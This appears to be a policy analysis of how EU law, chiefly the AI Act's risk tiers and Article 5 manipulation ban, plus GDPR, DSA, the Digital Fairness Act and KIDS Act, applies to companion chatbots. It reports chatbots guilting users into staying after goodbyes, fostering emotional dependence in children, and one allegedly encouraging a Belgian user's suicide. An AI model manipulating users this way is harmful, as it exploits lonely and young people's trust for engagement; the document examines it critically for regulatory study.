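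Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system that falls under Annex III if it only carries out a narrow procedural step, improves work that a human has already completed, detects patterns in earlier decisions, or prepares for an assessment. The Commission explains that such systems typically do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. Although a companion chatbot does not influence any official decision about its user, none of the four tasks resembles comforting somebody, and the Commission reads the list as exhaustive.

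The exemption is also unavailable to any system that profiles people, which includes automatically evaluating their health, preferences or behaviour using personal data. An emotion-reading companion that builds up a picture of its user would almost certainly do that, so it would remain high-risk under rules plainly written to address harm from decisions.

### When a companion becomes a medical device

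Article 6(1) applies if the AI system is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, and that product needs a third-party conformity assessment. These laws cover products such as lifts, pressure equipment, toys and medical devices. Most of them are irrelevant to a phone app, which leaves the Medical Device Regulation as the main possibility.

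That regulation covers products with a specific medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring, treating or alleviating disease, including mental illness. Guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group gives the example of software "intended to assess, monitor, and manage depression". Software for "life-style and well-being purposes" is not a medical device. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the line can be hard to draw, because products for managing depression may be for patients to use alone and may consist of mood questionnaires, exercises and videos, much like a wellness app.

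The risk tier therefore depends heavily on what the provider claims. A companion advertised as "someone to talk to when you feel low" is probably a wellness product. The same product could become a medical device if the provider claimed that it relieved depression. It would then be high-risk if its device class required a third-party assessment, which most devices in the lowest class don't need. This gives providers a reason to avoid medical claims. That is useful where it stops them from promising treatment they can't deliver, but it doesn't stop depressed people from using the product.

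A general-purpose assistant is harder to bring under the Medical Device Regulation, which does not cover general-purpose software just because someone uses it in a healthcare setting. But a medical device can have other purposes too, and authorities can consider the provider's promotional material and statements as well as the instructions. The Regulation would be more likely to cover an assistant sold for office work if its provider also promoted it as a treatment for anxiety.

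A companion chatbot built into a toy, such as a stuffed animal, could also be high-risk, because the toy safety rules are among the laws in Annex I. The European Commission's draft treats an AI system as a safety component if the provider intends it to prevent danger, or if its failure or malfunction could endanger health, and it counts serious psychological trauma as harm to health. If a toy told a child to hurt herself, that would seem to qualify as a dangerous malfunction, provided the risk was more than theoretical. It is much less clear that a toy has malfunctioned when a child can't bear to be parted from it, since the manufacturer may have intended that attachment.

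The draft also predates an amendment to the definition of a safety component. Parliament and the Council thought the original definition could make too many products high-risk, and in July 2026 they agreed to narrow it.

### General-purpose assistants and uses that nobody ruled out

Under the European Commission's draft, a system's intended purpose includes high-risk uses if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. A provider that sells an assistant for almost any task therefore can't avoid classification by keeping its description vague. Forbidding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote it.

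Taken literally, this could make many general-purpose assistants high-risk. A capable assistant can rank job applicants, so a provider that wanted to avoid the high-risk duties would have to clearly exclude that use in all of its materials. The same applies to an assistant that can interpret tone of voice, because emotion recognition is also on the list. Providers may well argue for a narrower reading before the Commission finishes the guidelines.

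Even on the broadest reading, the rule covers only uses that Annex III already names. An assistant could be high-risk because an employer might use it to sort CVs, but not because many users treat it as a partner. If it did become high-risk, its provider would need a risk management system under Article 9, which has to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. That assessment could then include emotional dependence, even though the assistant was classified as high-risk for an unrelated reason.

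### Duties on the underlying model

The Act places separate duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and these duties apply whichever tier a chatbot is in. The strictest duties are for models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. Providers of models with systemic risk must identify, assess and mitigate those risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

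The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out a way to meet these duties. Signing it gives a provider less legal protection than following a harmonised standard, which would create a presumption that the provider complies with the Act. As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked the EU's standards bodies to write such a standard for general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research.

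The Code requires every signatory with a systemic-risk model to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It also recognises that the danger may be greater over several exchanges, which is relevant to companion chatbots. But the definition fits a covert campaign to influence voters much better than a chatbot that makes one user feel guilty for saying goodbye.

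A regulator could reasonably reply that making users feel guilty for leaving becomes a large-scale matter when a provider builds it into a product with millions of users. But the regulator would still have to show strategic distortion, and warmth that users enjoy is a doubtful example. Other parts of the Code offer a more promising basis. Signatories must look for systemic risks beyond the four the Code specifies, and these may include risks to public mental health. Serious harm to a person's mental health can also be a reportable incident if the model directly or indirectly led to it, or is reasonably likely to have done so.

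Even with these duties, a companion chatbot needs to be placed in a suitable tier. A model provider examines what its model can do across every product that uses it, from coding tools to customer service. Often another company builds the companion app, decides how it will make money, and adds the persona, the stored record of what users confide and the unprompted messages. The model provider may never see a conversation. If an app runs on a smaller model below the systemic-risk threshold, nobody has a duty to assess systemic risk.

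The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, gives the AI Office exclusive power to supervise most systems built on a model from the same provider or corporate group. This lets the office examine a large assistant together with its model. National authorities generally remain responsible for a companion app that runs on another company's model, so supervision of a small app and its model may be split between a national authority and the AI Office.

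### When the duties apply

The Omnibus is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cobalt. It postponed the high-risk duties, mainly because the technical standards that providers need were late and many countries had not set up their authorities. It did not change the start date of the duty to tell users about AI.

| Date | What starts to apply | Relevance to companion chatbots |
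|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans | Manipulation and exploitation of vulnerable people |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models | Systemic-risk assessment and incident reports for the largest models |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50, and the Commission's power to enforce the model duties | Telling users that they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of synthetic content by systems already on the market in August, and the bans added in 2026 | Marking of generated text, voices and images |
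| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties under Annex III | Emotion recognition from voice, face or keystrokes |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties under Article 6(1) | Companions that are medical devices, and some toys |

A high-risk system that is on the market before its duties start to apply is also exempt until the provider makes a significant change to its design. The Omnibus explains that a single unit lawfully on the market is enough to extend this exemption to later units of the same type and model. This suits machines that stay the same for years, but companion providers often replace models, voices and memory systems, and it is uncertain which of those changes would count as significant. A provider that launched an emotion-reading companion in November 2027 could begin with no high-risk duties and would have a reason to describe each later update as minor.

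### Where Products A and B fall

Product A, the dedicated companion app, is in the transparency tier. Its provider advertises a partner who is always there, which is neither a use in Annex III nor a medical purpose. The app speaks in a voice the user chooses, but this is not emotion recognition. Because the product is meant to create attachment, the provider should probably remind users repeatedly that the partner is an AI system.

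Fairly small changes could move Product A up a tier. If the provider added voice calls that detected sadness in the user's voice, the app would fall under Annex III, with duties from 2 December 2027. If the provider advertised the partner as a treatment for depression, the app would probably become a medical device and could be high-risk from 2 August 2028. Making the partner more affectionate, or having it press users harder to stay, would not change the tier.

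Product B, the general-purpose assistant, is also in the transparency tier if we consider only its user's relationship with it. Redrafting her job applications does not make it an employment system under Annex III, which covers tools employers use to recruit or manage people. Its classification also stays the same when she starts calling it her partner, because the provider has not changed the product or its description. It might still be high-risk under the Commission's draft if the provider has not ruled out uses such as screening applicants.

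The provider of Product B may have heavier duties than the provider of Product A, although Product A is the one sold as a partner. If Product B's provider trained the underlying model and that model is above the systemic-risk threshold, the provider must assess risks, which may include risks to public mental health, and report serious incidents. Product A's provider has neither duty if it runs the app on another company's model.

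## Does the EU ban on manipulative AI reach companion chatbots?

The EU ban on manipulative AI can apply to a companion chatbot, but only if the chatbot causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to cause it. In practice, the ban protects children much better than lonely adults. It is in Article 5 of the AI Act and has applied since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) forbids manipulating or deceiving people in general, and Article 5(1)(b) forbids exploiting people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation.

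Neither provision depends on the system's intended purpose, although most other questions under the Act do. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, Article 5(1)(b) refers to "the objective, or the effect" of distorting someone's behaviour. A provider can therefore breach the ban with an AI office assistant as well as a dedicated companion app.

The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, dated 4 February 2025, give the fullest account of how the ban works. They don't bind courts or national authorities, but according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission itself has to follow them unless it can justify departing from them.

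### What each provision requires

| Element | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Behaviour | Materially distorts it, as an objective or an effect | Materially distorts it, as an objective or an effect |
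| Ability to decide | Appreciably impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision | No such element |
| Resulting decision | One the person would not otherwise have taken | No such element |
| Harm | Significant harm to that person, another person or a group, caused or reasonably likely | Significant harm to that person or another person, caused or reasonably likely |

An authority has to establish every element in the relevant column, along with a plausible causal link from the technique or exploitation to the behaviour and from the behaviour to the harm. The European Commission explains that Article 5(1)(b) doesn't require an impaired ability to decide because children and other vulnerable people already have less capacity to make informed decisions. Article 5(1)(b) doesn't mention a decision, so it fits relational harm better than Article 5(1)(a) does, because such harm often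 can't be traced to a particular choice.

Article 5(1)(a) covers "purposefully" manipulative techniques, which the European Commission interprets as those that are designed to control people's behaviour in a way that undermines their free choice, or that "objectively aim" to do so. Although the word "purposefully" suggests intent, a chatbot can meet this test even if nobody meant it to manipulate users, for instance because it picked up the technique from its training data. Manipulation that is "merely incidental" is exempt, as long as the provider has taken appropriate precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely.

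The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that legislators also extended the ban beyond the original proposal, from systems intended to modify behaviour to those that merely have this effect.

### Psychological harm and the Commission's two companions

The European Commission accepts that significant harm can be psychological, and that such harm "may accumulate over time and may not be immediately apparent". It gives the example of a companion app that uses human-like features and emotional cues to make users emotionally dependent, encourages addiction-like behaviour and could contribute to suicide. The example illustrates only the harm, and an app that fits it would not necessarily meet the other elements of the ban.

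The evidence behind the example is also weak. The Commission cites the study of Replika excerpts that users had posted on Reddit. That study catalogued what the chatbot said but could not measure how it affected people.

The Commission suggests judging whether harm is significant by how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and how repeated actions add up. These factors are sensible, but the Commission gives no method for weighing them. An authority would have to decide, for example, how six months of growing dependence compares with the comfort the same user got from the chatbot.

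Elsewhere in the guidelines, the European Commission describes a companion that falls outside the ban because it doesn't manipulate or deceive users in a way that is reasonably likely to cause serious harm, unhealthy attachment or dependency. This companion, too, is human-like, uses affective computing (technology that detects or simulates emotion) and makes users more engaged.

The two examples give a provider very little guidance on which features to avoid, because both companions are built to seem human and appeal to the emotions. They differ mainly in their likely effects on users. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026) is a report that a Sciences Po law clinic produced with BEUC, the European consumer organisation. The clinic tested Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI, and reviewed the relevant EU laws. The report concludes that Article 5 is of limited use against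 companions, partly because it is unclear which of their practices count as manipulative or deceptive.

### A guilty goodbye, every night for six months

Suppose a 40-year-old woman who lives alone and has been lonely for years uses Product A, the dedicated companion app. Every night for six months, she says goodnight at eleven and the chatbot replies that it will be all alone until she comes back. She feels guilty and stays another 45 minutes. The example is invented, but researchers have found manipulative replies to farewells in five of six popular companion apps.

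An authority could probably show that the message uses a technique covered by Article 5(1)(a). The best argument is that the message is purposefully manipulative. The European Commission distinguishes persuasion, which is open and respects people's choices, from manipulation, which often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. Here the provider gains a more engaged customer while the user loses sleep. The message may also be deceptive if it leads her to believe that the chatbot will suffer in her absence, though she knows that it is software. It is not subliminal, because she reads every word.

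If the provider had tested several replies and chosen the ones that kept users in the chat longest, it could hardly deny that the technique was purposeful. If the model had learned to reply this way without anyone intending it, the provider might call the behaviour incidental. That would be a weak defence if its records showed the same exchange every night for six months and the provider had done nothing.

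Material distortion means a substantial effect on behaviour. Forty-five minutes would be minor on one night, but over six months it adds up to more than 130 hours, mostly taken from sleep. She had also decided to leave and said so, which is good evidence that she would otherwise have acted differently.

It is harder to show that the chatbot appreciably impaired her ability to make an informed decision. She knows she can close the app and that she will be tired in the morning. However, the European Commission thinks an informed decision also requires some understanding of how the system may affect one's behaviour, and she may not know that the provider chose these replies to keep her talking. The Commission also cites a recital in the Act's explanatory preamble to show that the ban covers influence that people notice but can't resist, and guilt could work that way. A provider would answer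 that people often give in to guilt without losing the ability to decide.

The case is most likely to fail on harm. Her lost sleep could count as significant harm if it made her ill, and her isolation could deepen. But she was already lonely, and the European Commission excludes harm from outside factors that the provider could not reasonably foresee or control. The studies that followed chatbot users for up to a year found effects that were small or hard to interpret. An authority could try to show that the practice is reasonably likely to cause significant harm to users like her, without proving that it has harmed her, but it would probably need the provider's own data.

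Article 5(1)(b) doesn't cover a user merely because she is lonely. The European Commission reasons that loneliness is not a specific social or economic situation because anyone can be lonely, although exploiting it may still breach Article 5(1)(a). Article 5(1)(b) would cover her if she had a long-term mental impairment that amounted to a disability and the chatbot exploited it.

The same reading has an odd consequence for Product B, the general-purpose assistant whose user first wanted help with job applications. If she is unemployed, she may be in a protected situation, because the Commission says temporary unemployment can qualify. But Article 5(1)(b) would apply only if the assistant exploited a vulnerability that results from being out of work, not if it exploited only her loneliness.

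### The same goodbye to a 15-year-old

The case under Article 5(1)(b) is much stronger if the user is 15, and it probably succeeds if the provider knowingly serves teenagers. The first element is age, and the European Commission treats everyone under 18 as a child. It considers children especially likely to become attached to AI systems and therefore easier to manipulate. Its examples include a very similar system, one that simulates human emotion, fosters unhealthy attachment in children and manipulates how long they spend with it.

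The authority would still have to show material distortion, and the nightly 45 minutes would be evidence of that. It would not have to show that the chatbot impaired the teenager's ability to make an informed decision, which was one of the two difficult elements in the adult's case.

Harm, the other difficult element, is also easier to establish for children. The European Commission writes that a risk acceptable for adults may be unacceptable for children, and recommends a precautionary approach where there is uncertainty and the potential for significant harm. The possible harms it lists include anxiety, dependence, and less sleep and face-to-face contact. Precaution matters here because most research on companion chatbots has studied adults, so an authority that insisted on good evidence about teenagers might wait years for it.

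The provider's best defence is that it sends everyone the same replies and therefore doesn't exploit anyone's age. The European Commission's guidelines give this some support. Where Article 5(1)(a), on manipulation, and Article 5(1)(b), on exploiting vulnerabilities, both seem to apply, the Commission would give precedence to 5(1)(a) if the manipulation works regardless of a person's particular vulnerability. The authority could still take the user's age into account, but it would have to show that the user's ability to decide was impaired, which 5(1)(b) doesn't require.

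This defence would be weaker if the provider advertised to teenagers, adapted its replies to them, or knew that the farewells were harming them and carried on. It also relies on an order of precedence found in the guidelines but not in the text of Article 5(1)(a) or (b), so a court might apply both.

### Does the ban assume a transaction?

Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys argue in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* (forthcoming, 2027) that Article 5(1)(a) is poorly suited to this kind of harm. They say its "transactional-type framing" focuses on a decision that somebody was led to make, whereas the harm from a companion arises from the whole interaction and the emotions involved. They also argue that intention is a poor test because chatbots can manipulate people without anyone having designed them to.

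The point about intention is the weaker of the two, because the ban covers effects as well as objectives, so an authority doesn't have to prove that the provider meant to distort anyone's behaviour. Teo and colleagues acknowledge this wording but object that it mixes subjective and objective standards. They doubt a prohibition can rest on individual experiences when some users credit chatbots with improving their mental health and others have allegedly died after using them. The European Commission partly answers this by starting with the average member of the affected group and looking at particular individuals where that doesn't work, as with highly personalised manipulation.

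A provider could still challenge the European Commission's loose reading of "purposefully". The Commission says that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines. The provider could argue that this principle requires a stricter reading of the word, and a court might agree.

The objection about decisions is stronger. To explain material distortion, the European Commission draws on EU consumer law, which protects people from being misled or pressured into "transactional decisions" such as purchases. The Commission broadens the idea to include cases where someone is led to behave differently as well as to decide differently. This covers the guilty goodbye, where the user decides to leave and the chatbot changes her mind.

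It is not enough for what happened to the user of Product B. Nobody pressed her to stay, and she came to depend on the assistant over several months. An authority would struggle to name the decision the assistant distorted, or to say what she would have done otherwise. The objection therefore holds for dependence that grows out of ordinary warmth, but not for a tactic an investigator can find in the transcript.

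The objection has much less force against Article 5(1)(b), which doesn't require a decision. If the user of Product B were 15, an authority could argue that simulated affection had distorted her behaviour without having to identify when she chose that behaviour. Teo and colleagues have other doubts about applying this provision to teenagers. They think causation is hard to prove, and nobody has established where influencing someone's thoughts ends and distorting their behaviour begins. Both difficulties are real, but courts deal with similar questions of evidence and degree in many areas of law.

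The ban also covers harm that develops gradually. The European Commission says it doesn't matter when the harm occurs, as long as it is reasonably likely, and gives addiction-like behaviour as an example.

### The death of a Belgian user

*Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025), which is mainly about chatbots used for mental health support, applies the ban to a real suicide. In 2023, a Belgian newspaper reported that a man who had become extremely anxious about climate change had died by suicide after six weeks of intensive conversations with Eliza, a chatbot from Chai Research. The chatbot allegedly reinforced his despair and encouraged him to die, and his widow believes he would still be alive without it.

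Krook writes that Article 5(1)(a) could be read to ban such a chatbot outright, since its manipulation led to significant harm that built up over time. But Krook considers this a very high bar. The company wanted to offer friendly, engaging conversation, and the user's death did not serve its interest in keeping his attention. The user was also already in despair, so it would be hard to attribute his death to the chatbot alone. However, Krook suggests that providers can now foresee this kind of harm, because cases like this one are public.

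Krook relies partly on a recital from a 2023 draft of the Act and does not discuss the European Commission's guidelines, which make the ban look easier to breach. The Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot that leads some users into dangerous habits, though its provider did not intend this. The chatbot would breach the ban if it could distort users' behaviour in a significantly harmful way and the provider had not taken appropriate precautions. The guidelines also list a chatbot that encourages suicide as an example of physical harm. An authority would not have to prove that the chatbot was the only cause of a death, because the ban also covers harm that is reasonably likely.

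Krook compares the Belgian case with that of Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old. A coroner linked her death by self-harm to her depression and to harmful material online. Recommendation systems had shown her thousands of images and videos about depression and self-harm. Krook treats her case as a precedent for cumulative harm. The factual comparison is useful, but a British coroner's finding is not a precedent in EU law. Because the material Russell saw was itself about self-harm, her case is also little evidence of whether an authority could prove harm from months of affectionate conversation.

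That is the harder problem, and Krook identifies it well: seemingly insignificant conversations can reinforce a person's low mood over weeks, months or years.

Krook also questions the Commission's recommended precaution of being open with users about how the system works. In a Meta-funded study, people trusted an application more when it was labelled as using AI. If companion users react the same way, a provider that followed the Commission's advice on transparency could make its chatbot more influential.

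### Enforcement

A company that breaches either provision can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National market surveillance authorities handle most enforcement. According to the European Commission, they can act on their own initiative or on a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a breach. A parent who found that a chatbot had used guilt to keep a child from ending a conversation could complain without showing that the child had already been harmed.

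Enforcement started slowly. EU countries had until 2 August 2025, six months after the ban took effect, to designate their enforcement authorities, and many missed the deadline. In another post in its series on the bans, the Future of Privacy Forum calls the enforcement system highly fragmented and decentralised. Large assistants that run on their provider's own model now mostly come under the AI Office, which should follow the guidelines because it is part of the Commission. A national authority investigating a small companion app has more freedom to depart from them.

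Neither Krook nor Teo and colleagues cite any decision that applies Article 5 to a companion chatbot, and Teo and colleagues warn that courts may take many years to settle what the article means. A provider's internal experiments would probably be the best evidence for a first case. For example, records might show that the provider compared different farewells and chose the one that kept lonely users or teenagers online longest. Such records would be strong evidence of both the technique and its effect on behaviour, but the authority would still need separate evidence of significant harm.

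## Do other EU laws cover what the AI Act leaves out?

Other EU laws cover part of what the AI Act leaves out. Data protection, consumer and platform rules already apply to some companion chatbots, whatever their tier under the Act, and two proposals from autumn 2026 would go further. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service in May, found that the EU had no legal framework specifically for AI companions. The Commission has since proposed rules for companions that children can use, as part of a wider law on online safety.

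| Law | Status in December 2026 | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | In force | Processing personal data |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | In force | A commercial practice towards consumers |
| Digital Services Act (DSA) | In force | The type of online service and, for the strictest duties, its size |
| EU KIDS Act | Proposed on 17 September 2026 | Minors' access to the service |
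| Digital Fairness Act (DFA) | Proposed on 11 November 2026, to replace the directive above | A commercial practice towards consumers |

### Data protection and the Replika fine

A companion app constantly processes personal data because it stores what its users confide. The GDPR requires its provider to have a legal basis for this, such as consent or a contract, and to explain the processing clearly. It gives extra protection to data about health, sex life and sexual orientation, all of which people discuss with companion chatbots.

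In February 2023, before the AI Act existed, Italy's data protection authority (the Garante) ordered Luka, the American company behind the Replika app, to stop processing Italian users' data. The Garante was worried about children and emotionally fragile people because the app was meant to affect its users' mood. Replika had no age check and asked new users only for a name, an email address and their gender. The Garante also said Luka could not rely on a contract as its legal basis for processing children's data, because children cannot make a valid contract under Italian law.

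In May 2025 the Garante announced a €5 million fine against Luka. It found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing personal data at the time of the 2023 order, that its privacy policy was inadequate, and that it had no age check even though it claimed to exclude minors. It also found that the age check Luka added later was deficient. The Garante opened a separate investigation into how Luka trained its model.

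Emotional dependence was not among the grounds for the fine. Luka could have met every objection with a proper legal basis, a clearer policy and a working age check, without making Replika any less affectionate. The 2023 order is the more interesting precedent because the authority intervened over a risk to vulnerable users and did not have to prove that anyone had been harmed.

The GDPR also gives people some control over a companion's memory, since they can refuse consent or ask for deletion, but someone attached to a chatbot is unlikely to do either. BEUC's report with the Sciences Po law clinic describes the GDPR as promising on paper but weak in practice against language models, especially AI companions.

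### When the Digital Services Act applies to a chatbot

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates intermediaries, which carry, store or help people find information that mostly comes from others. A companion chatbot doesn't fit this description well because the provider's own system writes the replies. The DSA can still cover it as part of a platform or as a search engine.

Article 28 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms that minors can use to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. Micro and small enterprises are exempt (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*). In its guidelines on this duty, the European Commission warns that chatbots and companions built into platforms may make existing risks to minors worse and create new ones. Snapchat's My AI is an example of a chatbot built into a platform.

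Standalone apps are harder to classify. Character.AI lets users publish characters for others to talk to, so it somewhat resembles a platform. Product A, the invented companion app, keeps each persona private to one user, so it would probably fall outside the platform rules.

The Commission has designated one chatbot under the DSA's strictest tier. On 31 August 2026 it designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It is the first generative AI service to come under these rules, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, as Out-Law News reports in *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

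OpenAI had reported 120.4 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search feature in the EU in October 2025, and the figure later reached 159.1 million, so the size of the service was never in doubt. The legal difficulty was that ChatGPT composes an answer, while a traditional search engine returns a list of links. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argues for classifying the service by its function, which would make ChatGPT a search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the DSA's definition covers services that let people search "in principle, all websites", and that ChatGPT gained this ability when OpenAI added web access.

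OpenAI must now assess and reduce systemic risks, commission independent audits and give researchers access to data. The risks include harm to minors and serious consequences for people's physical and mental well-being. That could cover emotional dependence, and fits it better than the AI Act's duties on large models, which deal with manipulation mainly on the scale of whole populations.

However, the designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, and Vermeulen and Lemoine describe the duties as applying to that function. OpenAI could argue that the assessment does not cover conversations in which a user tells ChatGPT about her day and calls it her partner, because she is not searching the web. The Commission could answer that search is now fully integrated into the product, so the same model and memory serve both uses. The Commission's supervision over the coming months should show which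 view prevails.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH, 2026), a campaign group, proposes a more direct solution, which is for the EU to add "online chatbots" as a separate category when it reviews the DSA in 2027. This would end the argument over search, though a size threshold would still leave small companion apps outside the strictest tier.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

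The proposed Digital Fairness Act (DFA), COM(2026) 1100, would turn the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive into a regulation that applies directly in every member state and add a chapter on digital practices. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force.

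The proposal's most relevant provisions for companion chatbots are general rules for traders. Its main ban on manipulation applies to any trader with an online interface. It therefore matters little in practice that chatbots are missing from the list of covered services in The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026), which includes social media, online shops, booking sites and games. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) lists "AI agents acting on people's behalf" among the problems the proposal tackles, but an agent that books a hotel for its user is a different product from a companion.

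Article 10(1) bans traders from designing, organising or operating an online interface in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise to "materially distort" their economic behaviour. Annex I would add a blacklist of designs that are always unfair, and the Commission could extend the list on its own. The DSA already has a similar ban, but it covers only online platforms.

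The DSA defines an online interface as any software, including apps. If the DFA adopts that definition, an authority could treat how a companion chatbot responds to a goodbye as part of operating an online interface, even though the word "interface" suggests buttons and menus.

"Economic behaviour" also covers more than spending. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that Article 3(3) treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". This would write an interpretation of the current directive into law, so an authority could already try the argument.

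If the woman who says goodnight to Product A stays another 45 minutes because the chatbot makes her feel guilty, staying would count as a transactional decision. The authority would not have to prove significant harm, the point on which a case under Article 5 of the AI Act would be most likely to fail. It might still have to show that guilt impaired her ability to decide, because the current directive defines material distortion that way. But experiments on farewells, like the one De Freitas and colleagues ran, measure how long people stay after trying to leave, which is much closer to the evidence this law would require than to proof of lasting injury.

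The DFA would also define vulnerability more broadly than the AI Act. Besides age and disability, Article 5(3) refers to any "specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair a consumer's judgement. A recent bereavement or break-up could qualify. It is less clear whether long-standing loneliness would, though it is more likely to qualify than under the AI Act, where the Commission does not consider it a protected situation by itself.

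Other articles limit how a provider can use what users confide. Article 12 would prohibit advertising based on profiles that use sensitive data, so an app could not use what a user said about her depression to target advertisements. The Commission had considered a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but Article 12 does not include it. A provider might therefore still be able to target someone with advertisements because she seems lonely.

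Article 13 would ban some personalised pricing if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog describes this threshold as narrow, since traders need not collect extra data to find out. The threshold may be easier to meet for companion apps, because a user whose husband has just died has probably told the app, while an online shop would rarely have that information.

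The proposal is weaker on addictive design. The Commission wants users to be able to switch off features such as endless scrolling and pop-ups that encourage further purchases. Companion apps have some similar features, such as unprompted messages, but there is no comparable switch for a persona that is always available and always acts pleased to hear from its user. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes the new bans but objects that the proposal leaves too much responsibility with users. This objection is especially strong for companion apps, because the most attached users are the least likely to turn features off.

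Few of the arguments over the DFA have been about AI companions. Before the Commission published it, the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* mentioned chatbots that start intimate relationships with users as one way AI could worsen existing consumer harms. Sibony and colleagues say that whether the proposal would protect consumers in relation to AI agents still needs careful study. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre cites a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a lobbying watchdog critical of technology companies, that these companies were trying to weaken or stop the law. The measures then under discussion included switching addictive features off by default and letting users opt out of algorithmic recommendations, which mainly concern social media companies.

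Enforcement could be stronger than under current consumer law. The Commission would gain the power to investigate widespread infringements itself and to fine companies up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

### What the EU KIDS Act would change

The EU KIDS Act is the first EU proposal with rules written for AI companions. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, it would stop children under 15 from opening their own accounts on certain social networks and video-sharing platforms without help. The European Parliament's *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs* describes an earlier resolution in which Parliament asked for a minimum age of 16 and urgent action on companionship chatbots.

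The Commission took a different approach to chatbots, and regulates their design. Article 14 applies to AI companions and "general conversational chatbots" that minors can access. As Roeingh explains, their providers would have to:

- avoid features and behaviour that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies";
- by default, not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it;
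- assess risks before launch and keep monitoring them afterwards, though micro and small enterprises are exempt from the monitoring.

If a companion is built into a social network, video platform or game, the provider would also be barred from switching it on automatically, displaying it prominently or encouraging minors to use it, and opting out would have to be easy.

These duties address relational harm much more directly than the AI Act does. A provider would have to consider in advance how months of conversation might affect a child, and an authority would not need to identify a distorted decision or an injury. Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors.

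The text may not go that far. Roeingh points out that Article 14 does not ban emotional engagement, so providers would have to work out where attachment turns into dependency. Many people would want a chatbot to comfort a teenager after a bad day, while one that acts hurt when she leaves is easier to condemn. Providers would have little evidence to help them judge the cases in between, because most of the research has studied adults. Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests that toning down a very affectionate persona could even backfire.

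The memory rule is clearer but may be poorly targeted. The Commission reasons that persistent memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns, but Kirk's trial gives little support for singling out memory. The rule would also hamper ordinary use, since a homework assistant could not remember by default that a pupil struggles with fractions. The safety exception is sensible, because a chatbot's replies should take account of a child's mention of suicide the night before. But a provider can't tell in advance which disclosures will matter for safety, so it may store and analyse far more than it uses.

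Roeingh also criticises the proposal for defining companions and general chatbots separately when both carry the same duties. The shared duties seem to me a better choice than the separate definitions.

There is good reason to cover both. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) describes a YouGov survey of 970 French children aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents. Among 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% reported using general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, compared with 26% according to parents. Of the children that age who used generative AI, 14% said they confided in it.

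The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026) likewise welcomes a single framework for both kinds of product, and asks for clearer definitions and independent checks that the protections work. Such checks would help with a test as vague as "likely to create emotional dependencies", because otherwise the provider is the first to judge its own product.

### How the triggers compare with intended purpose

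Under the AI Act, a provider can largely determine its chatbot's risk tier by how it describes the product. It has less control over whether other EU laws apply, because calling an app a wellness tool does not change whose data it stores, whether children can open it or how it responds when a user says goodbye.

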